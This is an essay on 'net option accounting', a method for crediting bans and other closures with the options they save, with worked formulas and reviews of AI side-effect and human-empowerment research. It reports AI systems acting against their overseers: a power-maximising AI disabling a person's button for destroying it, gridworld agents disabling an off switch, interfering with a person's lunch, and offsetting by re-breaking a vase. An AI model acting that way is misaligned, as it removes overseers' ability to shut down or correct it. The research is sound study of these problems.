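# Net option accounting: crediting closures that prevent larger irreversible losses

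## Why a test for lost options condemns some good closures

Net option accounting is a way of judging acts that take choices away from people. It weighs the choices an act removes against those it saves from later destruction. It draws on several literatures, including environmental economics, the philosophy of freedom and research on the side effects of artificial intelligence (AI), but it is not an established method.

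Suppose a technology would let a small group kill everyone on Earth, on purpose or by mistake. The world's governments agree to give it up for good. They destroy the equipment and the stocks, close the laboratories that could rebuild them, and set up inspections that no later government can easily end. Most people would welcome this. But an assessor who judges large changes by whether they permanently shrink the range of things people can do has to record a loss, because people could use the technology before the agreement and cannot afterwards. If such permanent losses are the sign of a catastrophe, the agreement looks like a step towards one.

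Losing one technology out of thousands is sometimes too small a loss to matter, as a defender of the test might point out. But the assessor may have to count quite a large loss when a deadly technology is banned, because the methods behind it usually have other uses and a truly permanent ban has to reach some of those too. A ban on engineering new pathogens could stop some vaccine research along with the weapons, and the inspections would restrict people who never meant any harm.

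An assessor who counts what people can do today will see the options that the ban removes immediately, but not the loss it is meant to prevent, because that loss has not happened yet. Keeping the technology therefore counts as no loss until someone uses it.

Milder closures of this sort already have very wide support. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for keeping governments' choices about AI open, yet takes it for granted that no reasonable person would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely.

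### Why anyone would use such a test

Advanced AI might fix the shape of society for a very long time. People who try to judge the possible outcomes disagree about what a good future contains, but many agree that later generations should be able to make their own choices and correct their predecessors' mistakes. A test for lost options is meant to rely only on that point of agreement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that our present ideas about what is valuable may be confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, there is great value in preserving, and if possible improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Bostrom concludes that the most promising course is to ensure that a future humanity exists with great powers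 and a tendency to use them wisely.

Bostrom's argument supports preserving humanity's ability to judge and steer its future, but not necessarily everything people can now do. Humanity may steer just as well, or better, after giving up one means of destroying itself. So the argument supports counting options only as far as the count tracks that ability, and in the case of the deadly technology it may not.

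A more recent statement is *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay coins "viatopia" for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. It warns against aiming at a fixed ideal, because later generations have found their ancestors' utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, rather dystopian. Instead, it borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who called some things "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. *Viatopia* suggests that societies have primary goods too, and its provisional list includes very low levels of catastrophic risk. It adds conditions that help a society to steer, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible. These two aims usually go together, but they conflict in the case of the permanent ban, which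 lowers the risk by narrowing what people can do.

Researchers have also tried to write the idea into the objectives of AI systems. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective under which an AI system tends to increase the power of the humans around it, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system does not try to learn people's actual goals because, they argue, those goals change and an observer may be unable to identify them from behaviour. They expect such a system to avoid irreversible changes to the environment, among other things.

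The value of keeping options open is widely but not universally accepted. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* presents an objection from people whose main concern is future suffering. They worry about futures that go badly wrong, rather than those run by careful and well-meaning people, and in the bad futures the people who could correct the mistake are probably not the ones deciding. For them, preventing human extinction from causes other than AI therefore preserves little option value. The objection applies to any option count, because a chance to correct mistakes is worth little unless it is held by someone able and willing to use it.

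Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Bostrom's suggestion that people who care impartially about the long term should make reducing existential risk their sole priority, on the ground that many actions can shape the long-term future in other ways. This dispute is about priorities, and someone on either side can still think it wise to leave later people room to choose.

### Options, closures and irreversibility

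An option is something a person or group could bring about if they chose to. A closure is an act, rule or event that removes an option, temporarily or permanently. Closures can be good or bad. A landslide that blocks a road and a treaty that bans a weapon are both closures.

People who want to keep options open often recommend closures. Under the heading of keeping options open, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes restrictions on seizing resources in space, including bans on owning or using some of them, on the grounds that an early land grab could fix the distribution of power for a very long time. The essay also recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. An expiry date makes many closures easier to accept, but it helps less with a ban on a technology that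 could kill everyone, because the danger may return when the ban lapses.

Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. The word "irreversible" is therefore useful only with a cost and a timescale attached. People can restore a developed site, and even a forest, if they pay enough and wait long enough, so reversibility seems to be a matter of degree. In net option accounting, a closure is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost within the period the account covers.

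Sunstein then separates two things that environmentalists may mean when they call a loss irreversible.

- **Lost flexibility.** This sense comes from environmental economics. When people do not yet know how much they will need something, it can be worth paying to keep it available. An investor may buy land with gold under it although mining would lose money today, because ownership leaves the investor free to mine if costs fall. An irreversible act gives up that kind of freedom.
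- **The loss of something unique.** This sense comes from environmental ethics. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something that differs in kind from money and from other goods, and they do not think of a payment as putting it back. Sunstein's word for such goods is "incommensurable", meaning that they do not all fit on one scale. It does not mean that their value is infinite.

Adding and subtracting options works fairly well for lost flexibility but badly for unique losses, such as the loss of a species. Weighing a lost species against a number of saved options puts both on a single scale, and losses that are unique in this sense can't be measured that way. A net account can record that a closure destroyed something irreplaceable, but it provides no obvious way to determine how many other options would make up for it.

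Sunstein also remarks that irreversibility alone is no reason for precaution. The change must also be for the worse, and serious enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but nobody proposes special safeguards against it. The simple test counts every permanent closure as a loss, so it leaves out the requirement that the change be for the worse. Its users left this out on purpose, because deciding what is worse is the kind of judgement they hoped to avoid.

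They cannot avoid value judgements altogether. A test is value-light if it relies on few value judgements, and on ones that most people share, but it is value-free only if it relies on none. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys ways of defining the worst events that could befall humanity. It identifies one type of definition that uses no evaluative terms, which equates such a catastrophe with premature extinction. Greaves finds this type too narrow because it leaves out, for example, a permanent worldwide tyranny. An option test also covers such a tyranny, but anyone who uses it has judged that it is good for people to be able to choose, and that the choices of people not yet born count too.

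### Three quantities that share a word

People who speak of keeping options open may mean preserving the number of options, the value of being able to decide later, or the value of the best option available. One of these can change without the others, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same thing.

Heitzig and Potham propose a precise way to measure the number. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability of attaining it, reduce it for delay, and raise it to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2). They then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it scores log₂ k bits, so eight such goals score 3 bits. An exponent above 1 gives more weight to reliable goals. When it is 2, four goals that each have an even chance together count as much as one certain goal.

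Suppose a person has 1,000 sure goals and the ban on the deadly technology removes 100 of them. The score falls from about 9.97 bits to about 9.81, whether those 100 were ways of killing everyone or ways of curing the sick.

The value of being able to decide later depends on what people do not yet know, how likely they are to find out, and how much better they could then choose. If nobody will ever discover a good use for the technology, the ban destroys none of this value, even though the count has dropped by a tenth. If a safe and valuable use might turn up in twenty years, the loss could be considerable. Winter and Bullock use "optionality" in a similar sense. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the institutions, information and legal powers to act well later. A government with more of these decides better, even if the list of things people may do stays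 the same.

Another measure is the worth of the best option. Greaves considers a proposal to define humanity's potential this way, as the value of the best future that is still possible. By that measure, the ban does not reduce potential, provided that the best future does not need the technology. Most people would want that answer here, but Greaves shows that the measure fails in other cases. One is a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future remains possible, so potential has not drastically fallen, yet this is plainly a catastrophe. Greaves adds that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, so potential in this sense might never fall, even after extinction. Greaves concludes that a definition has to take account of how an event shifts probability from much better futures to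 much worse ones.

### The proposed repair

Net option accounting applies that lesson to the number of options and avoids, as far as possible, ranking futures by value. The balance is the number of options people can expect to have with the closure in place, minus the number they could expect without it. Options that the closed option would probably have destroyed therefore count in the closure's favour, and a closure counts as a loss only if its balance is negative.

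A similar problem arises in environmental law and economics. Sunstein argues that every side of a decision may involve irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may push a country towards nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own, and the money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. A rule against irreversible harm may therefore forbid both acting and failing to act. Sunstein instead compares how likely and how large the losses are on each side. Net option accounting does the same with options, which raises four questions.

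One concern is that the reasoning may be circular. An assessor who credits the ban with saving future options must already have decided that those options are worth counting and that the deadly option it closes threatens them. If those decisions rest on a prior belief that the ban is good, the calculation adds no independent support for that belief.

The probability of disaster matters because the ban is certain to remove its hundred goals, while the technology might never kill anyone. If that probability is low enough, the ban removes more options than it can be expected to save.

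The answer also depends on the period considered. A danger with a small chance of occurring each year causes little expected loss in a single year, but it is almost certain to occur within ten thousand years if nothing reduces it. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the technology may therefore disagree about the ban because one looks further ahead.

Finally, someone has to forecast the disaster that the ban is meant to prevent. If the ban works, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened, so a government that wants to close an option for its own reasons can earn credit for the closure by predicting one.

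## How a closure earns credit

To credit a ban with the options it saves, an assessor has to express the danger as a number of options. The simplest method needs four quantities. People have n options each year. The closure would permanently remove k of them, including the dangerous one. If the dangerous option stays open, there is a probability h each year that its use, by intent or accident, ends all options. Each year's options count γ times as much as the previous year's, with γ below 1.

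Suppose the closure goes ahead and removes the danger completely. People then have n − k options every year, and the discounted total is

(n − k) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = (n − k) / (1 − γ)

If the dangerous option stays open, people have n options this year. They have n next year only if they survive, which has probability 1 − h, and n the year after only if they survive twice. The total is

n × (1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + …) = n / (1 − γ(1 − h))

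The net option account is the first total minus the second. Setting it to zero gives the break-even share, the largest share of options that a closure may remove without showing a loss:

k/n = γh / (1 − γ + γh)

This is also the share of all discounted options that the danger would destroy if nobody closed it, so a closure shows a gain if it removes a smaller share.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard of 0.001 a year, γh is 0.00099, the denominator is 0.01099, and the break-even share is about 9%. If people start with 1,000 options, a closure that removes 50 of them leaves a discounted total of 95,000, against about 91,000 without it. The ban discussed earlier, which removed 100 of a person's 1,000 goals, leaves 90,000 and falls just short of breaking even. It would break even if the hazard were about 0.00112.

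The closure that removes 50 options has a net gain of about 4,000 discounted option-years. Each of the 950 remaining options is worth 100 discounted years with the closure and about 91 without it, so the credit is roughly 8,560. The disaster might also have destroyed the 50 removed options, so they too were worth only about 91 years each, and removing them loses about 4,550. An assessor who subtracts the gross loss of 5,000, or 100 years for each removed option, overstates the loss by including what the disaster was expected to destroy anyway.

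### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same hazard for every year. In practice the hazard may fall as people learn to handle a technology, or rise as the equipment gets cheaper and more people can buy it. If it would soon have fallen without a ban, the formula gives the ban too much credit.

The closure is also assumed to work perfectly. Most bans would only lower the hazard, from h to a smaller h′. The break-even share is then γ(h − h′) / (1 − γ + γh), which is proportional to the reduction in hazard. In the example, a ban that halves the hazard can remove up to about 4.5% of options and still break even, compared with 9% for a ban that eliminates it.

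The example assumes that no other danger threatens to end everything. If there is a 1% chance each year that another danger does so, the break-even share falls from 9% to about 4.7%, because many of the options the ban saves would be lost later anyway. A ban on one danger therefore earns more credit in a world that is otherwise safe.

Finally, the formula gives every option equal weight, so a cure for a disease counts as much as a new flavour of crisps. It also leaves out any growth in the number of options, and its result depends on their total, n, which nobody has a settled way to count. It sums discounted options over an unlimited future, so an account that stops at a fixed date would give a different share.

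These simplifications make 9% a poor guide to any real ban. The formula is more useful for showing what the credit depends on. If h is zero, the break-even share is also zero, so any closure that removes anything causes a loss.

### Measures that never give credit

Some measures of choice leave out h entirely. One such measure assumes that a single agent makes every decision in the world and never makes mistakes, and scores that agent by the best it could achieve. Whatever this agent could achieve without the deadly technology, it could also achieve with it, by leaving the technology unused. A ban only removes some of the agent's possible plans, so it can lower the score or leave it unchanged but can't raise it, however dangerous the technology would be if ordinary people had it.

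A well-known economic theory has this property. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps considered a person who picks a menu now and an item from it later, without yet knowing what they will want. His formula adds up the value of the best item on the menu for each taste the person might turn out to have. Adding items never lowers a menu's value, because the person can ignore them. The formula explains why people pay to keep options open, but not why they would pay to have one removed.

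Research on artificial agents has a similar measure called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent could pass into the future through its actions. When chance plays no part in the outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events the agent could bring about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the behaviour achieving this maximum is "not a model of what the human will do" and serves only to score the situation. The agent could already choose never to touch the deadly technology, so taking the technology away cannot raise the score.

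This changes if somebody else holds the technology. The agent cannot decide to leave it unused, so the assessor has to predict what the holder will do, and taking the technology from the holder can increase what the agent is able to achieve. A ban can also help when there is a risk of an accident, but only if the agent has no other way to prevent it. An agent in full control could dismantle the equipment on the first day, so it would gain nothing from a ban.

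Other people's behaviour can reduce someone's options even when nobody forbids anything. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to help one person in small simulated worlds where a bystander was also pursuing goals. They measured influence by assuming that everyone would behave as expected, rather than in the best conceivable way. Depending on the conditions, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, for example by moving boxes into the way. An account that lists only what the rules permit would miss both these losses and the gain from stopping them.

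### Temptation and the number of holders

A person may also want protection from their own future choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model this with menus in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They give each item two scores, u for how good the person thinks it is and v for how tempting it is. A menu's value is its highest u + v minus its highest v.

Suppose an evening's work has u = 4 and v = 0, while a party has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only work is worth 4. If the party is also available, the highest u + v is still 4, so the person still works. But the menu's value falls to 2, because resisting the party takes effort.

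The person in this example would pay to have the party cancelled, although they were never going to attend. Net option accounting gives the cancellation no credit for satisfying that preference. If h is zero, its formula treats a dangerous option as harmless, even when people spend a great deal on guards and inspections to keep h at zero. An assessor could include this burden by counting the options people lose by spending time and money on these precautions.

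With a deadly technology, the number of people who have access to it may matter more than any one person's self-control. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, but each estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

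1 − (1 − p)^N

The probability rises quickly with N. In one of their examples, each actor has about a 16% chance of making the mistake, so with four actors the chance that at least one makes it is about half. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and one of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

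The same expression can give a value for h. Suppose each holder of a deadly technology independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of using it or letting it escape. The results below use a discount factor of 0.99.

| Holders | Yearly hazard | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 90% |

Restricting access may therefore earn most of the credit that a total ban would. A rule that cuts the number of holders from 100 to 10 could remove about 45% of all options and still break even. Closing the technology to the last ten holders could justify removing only another 9% of the remaining options.

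These figures depend on the holders making mistakes independently, which they may not do if they share information or copy one another. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest remedies that leave the option open, such as agreeing to follow a majority vote, and these would reduce the credit a ban could earn.

One objection is that lone dissenters have sometimes done a lot of good, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Part of the reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is a good reason not to treat every widely held power as a hazard, but it is a weak argument against closing an option whose use would kill everyone.

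The curse can also prevent a closure or cause a bad one. If a treaty needs every state to ratify it, one state that underestimates the treaty's value can block it. If any single actor could impose a permanent closure on the world, the actor with the most alarming forecast would tend to decide whether to close, so there would be too many closures.

### A measure that predicts what people will do

Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power can give credit, because it starts from a prediction of how people behave. They published a first version in 2025 and a revised one in 2026. The basic quantity in both is a person's capability to attain a goal g from a situation s, written C(s, g). In the 2026 version,

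- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if events have come to an end without it;
- C(s, g) = δ × the expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise, where s′ is the next situation and δ is a number just below 1 that reduces the score for delay.

This is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay, as before. In the same notation, the person's individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

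where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and ζ is the exponent above 1 that favours reliable goals.

To find the expected value in the third line, an AI system needs a model of what a person with each goal would do in each situation. It also has to predict what everyone else will do, averaged over the goals they might have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a simple model of the person. With some probability they act out of habit, which includes following social norms. Otherwise they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how well they think the action serves their goal. If β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the action they think is best. Their beliefs about other people may be wrong.

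Closures earn credit in the measure only because of this behaviour model. If the model describes one perfectly rational person acting alone, C is the best that person could do, and removing an option cannot raise it. Once the model allows for mistakes or other people, a ban can make every remaining goal more likely to be achieved.

Suppose a person can attain 1,000 goals unless a disaster, which has probability q, comes first. With an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, the sum is 1,000 × (1 − q)². A ban that removes 100 of the goals and eliminates the danger changes the sum to 900, so it raises the person's power if q is above about 5.1%. With an exponent of 1, q would need to be above 10%. The higher exponent makes a ban easier to justify because it favors reliable goals.

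The logarithm could matter even more. If an assessor scored each year in bits, gave extinction a score of zero and added up the years, the break-even point in the earlier example would be 463 options out of 1,000 instead of 90, because halving a large number of options lowers a year's score by only one bit. Heitzig and Potham combine the years differently, but the comparison shows how much the result can depend on the choice of scale, even when the danger is the same.

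A closure can also raise measured power when none of the options is dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that decides how many actions to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 when β = 3 and the exponent ζ = 2. Cutting a list of 100 actions to 19 raises the person's power from about 1.5 bits to 2.4, because they make fewer mistakes. Binding promises have a similar effect. They leave an AI system with fewer options but let the people around it plan better. Neither gain counts as credit in the sense used so far, because neither closure saves anything from destruction.

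### Withholding the means of harm

Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI system designed to increase human power would be careful about giving people the means to harm themselves. Having the means adds a little to a person's power now, but using them could destroy much more of it later, so the system would provide them only if it judged the person very unlikely to use them. They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because its objective gives most weight to the people with the least power. They offer both predictions as hypotheses, without a formal analysis.

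Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper does work through one case. An AI system can give a person a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. While awake, the person has a power of x, measured as an effective number of goals. The pill adds v, a number between 0 and 1, and in a coma only one goal is left, which is staying alive. If the person has the pill, they take it at each step with probability p. For large x, and with typical settings, the system should hand it over only if p is below roughly

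((1 − γ)/γ) × (v/x²)

With γ = 0.99 and x = 100, this limit is about v/1,000,000, so the system gives the pill only if the chance of use at each step is less than about one in a million.

The calculation has the same structure as the basic model. Before the simplification for large x, one side of the condition is pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ), which is the break-even share with p in place of h. The two approaches differ on the other side, which is the value of having the pill. An assessor who only counted goals would hand over the pill if p were below about one in 9,800, assuming the pill added one full goal. The AI system is about a hundred times stricter, because its objective penalizes a fall to almost no power far more than the loss of one goal among a hundred.

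The same reasoning can favour keeping an AI system running. In another case from the 2026 paper, a person may have one button that pauses the system and another that destroys it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the system would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently deprive the person of its help. In their calculation for a person whose power is 100 with the system and 90 without it, the system disabled only the destroy button if it expected the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven and the chance of destruction was not negligible.

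This closure earns credit, but only if the system estimates that people are better off with it. A system that overestimates its own usefulness would have a reason to remove the option that people would need most. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. But if the measure or the system's model of the world is wrong, the behaviour could occur even when it reduces human power.

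They prove that seven conditions on how to combine goals, such as ignoring the goals' labels and preferring reliable goals, determine the formula for individual power, except for its unit and exponent. They choose 2 for the exponent based on arguments about symmetry and simplicity. The formula for attaining a single goal has weaker support, because their conditions only narrow it down to a family of formulas, from which they pick the simplest for convenience.

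The result about the number of actions is proved for one person who makes mistakes in a particular way, and the result about the two buttons relies partly on approximations and numerical calculation. In the 2025 paper's one experiment, an AI system in a small simulated world learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. This is evidence that such a system can open up options for people, but the experiment did not test whether the system would withhold a dangerous option.

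### Direct and overall liberty

Political philosophers have long argued over a similar subtraction. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick held that government coercion promotes liberty so far as it prevents worse coercion by private individuals. Klein and Clark (2010), in *Direct and Overall Liberty*, use this idea to distinguish two ways of ranking policies. Direct liberty counts only the coercion in a policy and its enforcement. Overall liberty also counts the coercion that the policy will cause or prevent elsewhere and in later years. Direct liberty resembles gross option loss, and overall liberty resembles the net option account.

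Klein and Clark list weapons among eleven areas where they think the two rankings may disagree. A law against owning a weapon restricts people who may be no danger to anyone, but it can increase overall liberty by preventing violence. They accept this for weapons of mass destruction and agree that governments should control them, but are unsure how far the controls should go. They are more doubtful about guns, partly because armed citizens may restrain a government. An option count should include that effect too, because a ban that leaves the government as the only holder of a weapon reduces the danger from private owners but may also increase the danger from the government.

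The two approaches cover different losses. For Klein and Clark, liberty is about coercion, so being too poor to do something does not make a person less free. An option count includes anything that people can no longer do, whatever the cause. It therefore gives full credit for preventing an accident or a natural disaster, which a count of coercion might leave out.

Klein and Clark see two difficulties in adding up overall liberty. Someone has to know all the effects of a policy, and then weigh the good against the bad. They do not propose a way to do the sum, and they quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought that measuring liberty was perhaps "the greatest single theoretical challenge confronting the aspiring libertarian". The break-even formula can do the sum only because it assumes that all options count equally and that somebody knows h.

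They presume that the direct effects settle the matter unless there is a strong case otherwise, because direct effects are easier to see and predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. They also believe the two rankings usually agree, but admit that their political commitments incline them to play down the exceptions. An assessor of closures could similarly require good evidence of the hazard before giving any credit. That would guard against invented hazards but delay action against a real hazard that nobody has yet seen cause harm.

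Klein and Clark add that a policy increases overall liberty if it leaves people with more liberty than they would have had without it, even if that is less than they had the day before. The net option account makes the same comparison.

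## What the closure is compared with

A net option account compares two courses of events, at most one of which will ever happen. The assessor has to decide what the other would have been, and that decision can change the result from a loss to a gain.

Suppose a closure is certain to remove 5 options, and that without it a disaster would destroy 50 others with probability p. For simplicity, assume that the disaster would spare the 5, that the closure prevents it completely, and that the account covers a single period. Compared with the day before, people have 5 fewer options. Compared with what they could expect if nobody acted, they have 50p − 5 more, which is a gain if p is above 10%. If someone else would have imposed the same closure anyway, imposing it makes no difference.

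Researchers who study the side effects of AI face the same choice. They want to train a system to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases in its way, and without a list of everything it must not break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do this by subtracting a penalty from the system's reward at every step. The penalty depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline, and they found that a badly chosen baseline can create an incentive for the system to do harm.

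### Three baselines

They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the system began work.
- Inaction throughout is the world as it would be by now if the system had never done anything.
- Inaction for the last step only is the world as it would be if the system had acted as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this "stepwise" baseline.

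Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline matches a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Someone who uses the starting state assumes that the world already suits them. Someone who uses inaction throughout assumes that it would come to suit them if the system left it alone, and someone who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep adjusting to what the system does. An assessor who compares a ban with the day before it therefore assumes that the options people had that day would have lasted. When the ban is on a technology that could kill everyone, the dispute is about whether those options would have lasted.

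The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. Once a system has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break no matter what the system does next. The breakage is then part of the baseline, so the system is not penalized for it. Both papers correct for this by simulating what follows with the action and without it, then comparing the results. Nearly all the benefit of a ban is delayed, so an assessor has to look ahead in the same way.

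### From lost options to net credit

Krakovna and colleagues count options as states of the world that the system could still bring about. The reachability of a state s from a state x is

R(x; s) = the highest expected value of γ^N that the system can achieve

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to s, and γ, the discount for each step, is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average fall in R over all m states:

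(1/m) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The worked example has two vases and so four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both are intact, the system can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. If the second vase is broken in the baseline and the first is intact, only one state that was reachable in the baseline is out of reach, so the penalty for breaking the first vase is halved to 1/4.

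Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of possible goals, which can even be random, and asks how well the system could do at each. Both measures fit a general form:

Σ w × f(baseline value − current value)

The sum is over states, goals or options. Each has a weight w, and the rule f turns a difference into an entry in the account. In an option count, an option's value can be the probability that people will be able to bring it about.

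The choice of f decides whether a closure can earn credit. In the example at the start of this section, each of the 5 removed options has a baseline value of 1 and a current value of 0, so the difference d is 1. Each of the 50 threatened options has a baseline value of 1 − p and a current value of 1, so d is −p. With equal weights, the recorded loss is as follows.

| Rule | p = 0 | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
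|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decreases only: max(d, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Absolute difference: size of d, ignoring its sign | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Signed difference: d | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 | −20 |

Relative reachability counts only decreases, so saving the 50 options gets no credit, however likely the disaster was. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference and counts the rescue as a further disturbance, so the closure scores worse as the danger grows. Only the signed difference gives net credit. It equals the net option account with the sign reversed, because a positive d is a loss.

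A closure earns credit only if the assessor uses both a signed difference and a baseline that includes the danger. All 50 threatened options were still available the day before the closure, so an assessor who uses that starting state as the baseline finds d = 0 for each of them and records a loss of 5 under every rule.

A signed sum can hide an irreversible loss. If a system breaks one vase and saves the other from being broken, it can reach two states whether or not it acts, so the sum is zero even though a vase is permanently lost. Richens, Beard and Thompson give a medical example in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, a gain of 30 percentage points. But 10% of all patients would have recovered untreated and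 are killed by the second treatment, while the first kills nobody.

Richens and colleagues prove that the signed difference always equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 30 − 0 for the first treatment and 40 − 10 for the second. A ban on engineering pathogens could resemble the second treatment if it prevented a laboratory escape but also blocked a vaccine that would have stopped a natural epidemic. Anyone who thinks causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one can multiply the harm by a factor above 1, as Richens and colleagues suggest. A factor of 2 raises the break-even value of p from 10% to 20% for the closure that removes 5 options.

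Separating harm from benefit requires knowing what would have happened in each case. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the system to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase itself in the others, but the system can't determine which case it is in from an average over both. They do not see how to make the distinction outside a simulation. An assessor of a ban has the same difficulty, but can at least calculate the signed difference from averages. That is a practical reason to use it, even though it hides the harm.

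### Interference and offsetting

The 2018 paper tests the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated grids where a system moves one square at a time. The system learned by tabular Q-learning, which means it kept a table of how much reward each action was likely to bring in each situation and corrected it from experience. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and the published scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that worked best.

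In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The system gets a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten, the system can no longer reach any state with the sushi in it. A system that is penalized for departing from the starting state therefore has a reason to stop the person from eating. The researchers call this interference.

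In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the system gets its reward for taking the vase off. If the baseline is inaction throughout, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the system may be penalized at every later step for leaving it intact. It scores higher by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

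| Baseline | Stopped the person eating? | Put the vase back to break? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, with relative reachability and attainable utility | No |
| Inaction throughout | No | Yes, with most penalties |
| Inaction for the last step only | No | No |

One exception was a cruder penalty based only on whether the system could return to the starting state. It did not cause interference because the system could never return, so interfering could not preserve that option. Other penalties avoided offsetting when the comparison was inaction throughout, because they counted only decreases and ignored delay. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty that the system could remove by putting the vase back. In their own tests, Turner and colleagues also found interference when the comparison was the starting state and offsetting when it was inaction throughout.

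Another test shows a reason to penalise gains. A system could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With inaction throughout as the baseline, systems using relative reachability or attainable utility penalties disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, and left it alone when the penalty used absolute differences. Staying on increases what a system can do, so a penalty that ignores gains does not discourage disabling the switch.

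Neither paper tested a signed difference, but it would probably remove the reason to put the vase back, because the rescued vase would earn credit for as long as it stayed whole. It would probably also bring back interference. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction throughout, its value is the same whatever the system does, so a system that minimises a signed loss maximises its own options, and it has more options if the sushi is still there. The 2020 paper tested a reward of nearly this kind, for being able to complete future tasks, and the system took the sushi once per round on average. It stopped taking the sushi when the reward left out tasks that would have been impossible if the system had done nothing.

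A ban on a deadly technology is interference in this sense, since it stops other people from doing something irreversible. The side-effects researchers were trying to prevent such behaviour, whereas net option accounting is meant to reward some of it. The approaches differ partly in whose options they count. The gridworld penalties covered only the system's options, so they ignored the person's loss of lunch. An account that covers everyone's options includes that loss, but it still favours stopping people whenever their choice would destroy more options than it uses.

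These were early experiments on toy problems. The exact method compares every pair of states and needs a perfect simulator to produce the baseline, so it works only in very small worlds. The 2020 paper replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network. With the network, the agent interfered with the sushi about once in twenty rounds and avoided side effects less reliably than with the exact method.

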